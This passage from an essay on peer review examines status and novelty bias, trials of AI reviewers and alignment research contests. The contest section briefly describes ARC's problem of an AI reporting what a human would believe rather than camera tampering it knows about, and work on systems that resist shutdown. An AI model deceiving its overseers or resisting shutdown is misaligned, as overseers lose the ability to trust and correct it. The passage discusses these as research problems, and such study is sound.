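Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought that the data supported the conclusions better, although both were the same. The effect may be smaller for other papers, because reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject this one, and a name probably matters most when the decision is close. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. Hiding names may therefore help unknown authors mainly by removing their famous competitors' advantage.

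*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found a similar bias in a larger set of papers. At WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, each of 500 papers was assigned to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 for one from a top university and 2.10 for one from a top company. A multiplier of 2.10 would raise a 30 per cent chance of a positive review to 47 per cent. Part of the difference may come from who reviewed which papers, because reviewers chose which ones to bid for, and those who saw names favoured papers from top institutions.

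*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers have a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers can see authors' names. The conferences chose their own rules, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Hiding names doesn't help every outsider. In an earlier experiment with 1,498 economics papers, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, authors outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were.

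### New ideas before and after the results

Two large studies seem to conflict on whether reviewers give lower scores to novel proposals. The first, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), describes a grant competition the researchers ran at an American medical school. It drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 senior and junior faculty members, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature.

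The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for factors such as the author's publication record. The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. This estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores because the researchers lacked background information on many applicants. They also could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have scored lower because they were worse proposals.

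Boudreau and colleagues assigned the reviewers at random, which supports a firmer conclusion about expertise. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. They think specialists notice more faults. An alignment funder who sends one proposal to a specialist and another to a generalist should therefore not compare the two scores directly.

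The second study, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), covers manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including *Cell* and 47 physics journals. It measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in a paper's references were. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth; the average acceptance rate was 32 per cent. At *Cell*, editors favoured the most novel papers by 18 points even when the reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. But across the journals, papers also did better if most of their references were conventional.

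Both findings can hold because the medical faculty judged ideas before anyone had tested them, while the journals judged finished research. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, in which an idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubted it beforehand. In a made-up example, a reviewer gives an idea a 10 per cent chance of being right, then sees a result that is 20 times more likely if the idea is right than if it is wrong, which raises the chance to 69 per cent. A reviewer who reads only the proposal still puts the chance at 10 per cent and can reject the proposal without any bias against new ideas.

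The journal data also leave out many failures. The researchers needed a published version of each paper to measure its novelty, so about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing. The data also exclude novel papers that no journal published, and authors may have dropped their weakest new ideas before writing them up.

Conceptual alignment research remains untested, like the medical proposals, so at every stage its authors face whatever penalty reviewers apply to untested ideas. An experimentalist with an odd hypothesis can avoid that penalty by running a small test first, which is a good argument for cheap early grants.

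### Papers that editors missed and people who stayed away

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals about a decade earlier. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. Papers with better reviews generally received more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, and editors had turned away 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers.

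This result suggests that editors could not recognise the most influential papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them. The journals accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published, and a random choice of 62 would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Some of the rejections may also have been correct, since a journal for doctors can reasonably refuse a good paper on biotechnology.

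*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that, for 93 per cent of the journals studied, papers the journal had rejected later received fewer citations than the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Reviewers seem able to sort ordinary work but bad at spotting exceptional work, as Cortes and Lawrence also found. This is a serious weakness for alignment funders who hope that one unusual idea will make up for many failures.

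Other people never submit anything. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for them by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 of these scientists' subfields with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield than they otherwise would have. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more, and their extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

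Many of the newcomers came from other fields. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or editorial posts to keep them out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. But fewer outsiders entered the field where the star's collaborators formed a close network or held positions that controlled funding and publication.

There are hundreds of thousands of life scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their estimates to fields organised differently. If something similar happens in alignment, though, a study of rejected applications would miss it, because a funder might treat every applicant fairly and still never hear from a capable biologist who had an objection but assumed the field's best-known writers had already considered it.

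### Trials of AI reviewers

Most trials of AI reviewers test whether they find faults. The organisers of the Alignment journal summarised several such trials. They report that in the AAAI conference's 2026 trial, 46.6 per cent of reviewers thought the AI caught problems people would struggle to find, and 49.4 per cent thought it missed things people would catch. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. The AI's weakness at judging novelty would matter most for unconventional work.

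The AAAI team also made a benchmark from 120 papers that the conference had already accepted, planting one error in each altered copy. Their reviewing system found more of the errors than a single prompt to the same kind of model did. This is a sensible test of whether a reviewer can find flaws, but no similar test exists for recognizing merit, because nobody can plant an unconventional idea in a paper and be sure that it is good.

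In 2025 the ICLR conference used an AI system to check more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately alert reviewers to vague comments or questions that the paper already answered. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. Clearer objections would help a newcomer respond, but the trial did not test whether the reviewers' decisions improved.

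The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, compared AI and human ratings for 33 to 45 papers. Ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro agreed with human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with one another. The sample was small, and newer models may do better. But agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of how well an AI system judges unconventional work, because the system could match them by copying their preference for familiar ideas.

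None of these trials appears to have separated unconventional papers from the rest. Researchers could do so with a version of the Nobel experiment, giving an AI reviewer the same alignment argument twice, once in the field's usual vocabulary and once in the language of economics or biology, and comparing the scores. This is much easier with AI reviewers than with people, because each new session starts without memory of the first version.

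### Why alignment's error rates may be higher

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed this much even though most of them knew what a good machine-learning experiment looks like. They agreed less on which papers needed an ethics review, a newer task. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what to flag. Alignment reviewers from different research agendas face a similar uncertainty about which problems matter.

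In Cortes and Lawrence's model of their data, the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores, after correcting for each reviewer's generosity, is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50. If the variance from personal opinion (1.27) were twice as large in alignment, the correlation would fall to roughly 0.34, and a funder would need twice as many reviewers to average out the noise equally well. The doubling is a guess. More reviewers would not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for a famous name.

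Status could also matter more in alignment. Huber's reviewers had a complete paper with data, and the author's name still changed their opinion of whether the data supported the conclusions. A conceptual argument gives reviewers even less to check. However, alignment evaluators sometimes examine work much more thoroughly than a conference reviewer can. Open Philanthropy's reviewers still disagreed about MIRI, but their process should lead to fewer careless mistakes than reviewing at a conference with thousands of papers.

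### Contests for alignment ideas

Open contests award money for ideas with little regard for the entrant's career. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize in four rounds from November 2017 to the end of 2018. Paul Christiano funded it and helped judge the first round. Entrants had to publish new alignment work online, and the judges chose winners using their own judgement rather than a scoring formula. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, held a larger contest on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge.

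| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | More than 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Second round | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Third round | From 12 people | 2 | $10,000 |
| Fourth round | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ARC's contest | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |

Most of the money in the AI Alignment Prize went to people already in the field. In the first round, two of the six winners worked at MIRI and two at the Foundational Research Institute, a group that studied risks of extreme suffering. The other two, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, had no affiliation and got $2,000 each. The judges were still willing to reward an entry they disagreed with. They said they were not fans of Maxwell's overall proposal but found its philosophical ideas intriguing.

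Several winning ideas lasted. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for it. He later expanded it into a paper with David Manheim. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, won prizes in the third and fourth rounds for work on limiting an AI system's side effects. One of his methods penalises a system for changing its ability to achieve other goals. He and his colleagues later tested it in simulated environments and published the results at NeurIPS. But Garrabrant already had a job in the field, and Turner might well have continued without the prize. The organisers ended the contest because participation kept falling.

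ARC's problem involves an AI system that predicts what a security camera will show. The system has information that a thief has tampered with the camera, although the picture looks normal. The task is to train the system to report that information instead of what a person watching the screen would believe.

ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. It had already published a long report with strategies and a counterexample to each, meaning a situation in which the strategy would fail. An entry could win if it handled the published counterexamples, even if ARC's researchers then thought of a new one. This standard was much clearer than the one most alignment proposals face, and an outsider could learn it by reading one document.

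No entry solved the problem, and the largest prizes were $20,000. Newcomers could win, but insiders also did well. One $20,000 prize went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, who later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, shared a prize with Leo Gao and later joined ARC. Holden Karnofsky, a head of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

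ARC said that some entries contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Later that year it focused mainly on another approach, a mathematical account of informal explanations for a network's behaviour. The contest seems to have done more to find and encourage people than to solve the problem.

A later contest, AI Alignment Awards, offered $100,000 for work on two problems and announced its winners in 2023. One problem was how to design a capable system that does not resist being shut down. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, won a prize for proposing to train systems to have no preference between shutting down earlier and later. He later published theorems about the problem in a philosophy journal, and he and his colleagues tested the idea on simple artificial agents. This shows that a contest can reward an approach from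 another discipline, though alignment researchers already respect the one he drew on, decision theory.

Records of winners can't show what the judges missed. ARC gave nothing to 141 of its 197 entries. It published the main types of strategy it had received, with its objections, so readers can check its general reasoning but not its decision on each entry. Christiano was also involved in both earlier contests, so an idea he undervalued could have lost twice for the same reason.

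### Comparing anonymous proposals

One suggestion from within the field is a contest in which judges compare two anonymous alignment proposals and decide which one better handles each problem on a list of possible safety problems. If the winners gained status, researchers would have more reason to focus on merit than on pleasing influential people.

Nobody appears to have tried this in alignment. Entries to the AI Alignment Prize were public, under names or pseudonyms, and ARC does not seem to have hidden names either. Open Philanthropy's anonymised reviews of MIRI hid the reviewers' names, but the reviewers knew whose work they were reading. Machine-learning conferences hide authors' names, but their reviewers usually score one paper at a time.

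The status experiments are a good reason to try blind judging, though names are hard to hide in a small field. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that could identify who wrote 40 to 50 per cent of anonymous papers from the papers themselves, and 80 per cent for the most prolific authors. Alignment researchers often have their own vocabulary, so a judge might recognise a well-known theorist within a page. If judges could tell well-known authors from unknown ones, the bias towards well-known authors would return. The organisers could ask judges to guess who wrote each entry and check whether the guesses affected the results.

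Hiding names would not stop judges from marking down unfamiliar ideas. The medical faculty in Boudreau's experiment did not know who had written the proposals, and they still gave the most novel ones lower scores. Checking both proposals against the same list of problems might help a little, because a judge would have to say what an unfamiliar proposal gets wrong. But researchers from different agendas would write different lists. ARC avoided this difficulty by asking about one problem and publishing its counterexamples first.

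Comparing entries in pairs also takes a lot of work. Ranking all 197 of ARC's entries this way would take at least 1,200 comparisons, even if the judges never contradicted themselves. A shortlist of 20 has only 190 possible pairs, but somebody must first choose the shortlist and could reject an unconventional entry at that stage. As with rejected forum posts, the organisers could test these choices by secretly adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the shortlist.
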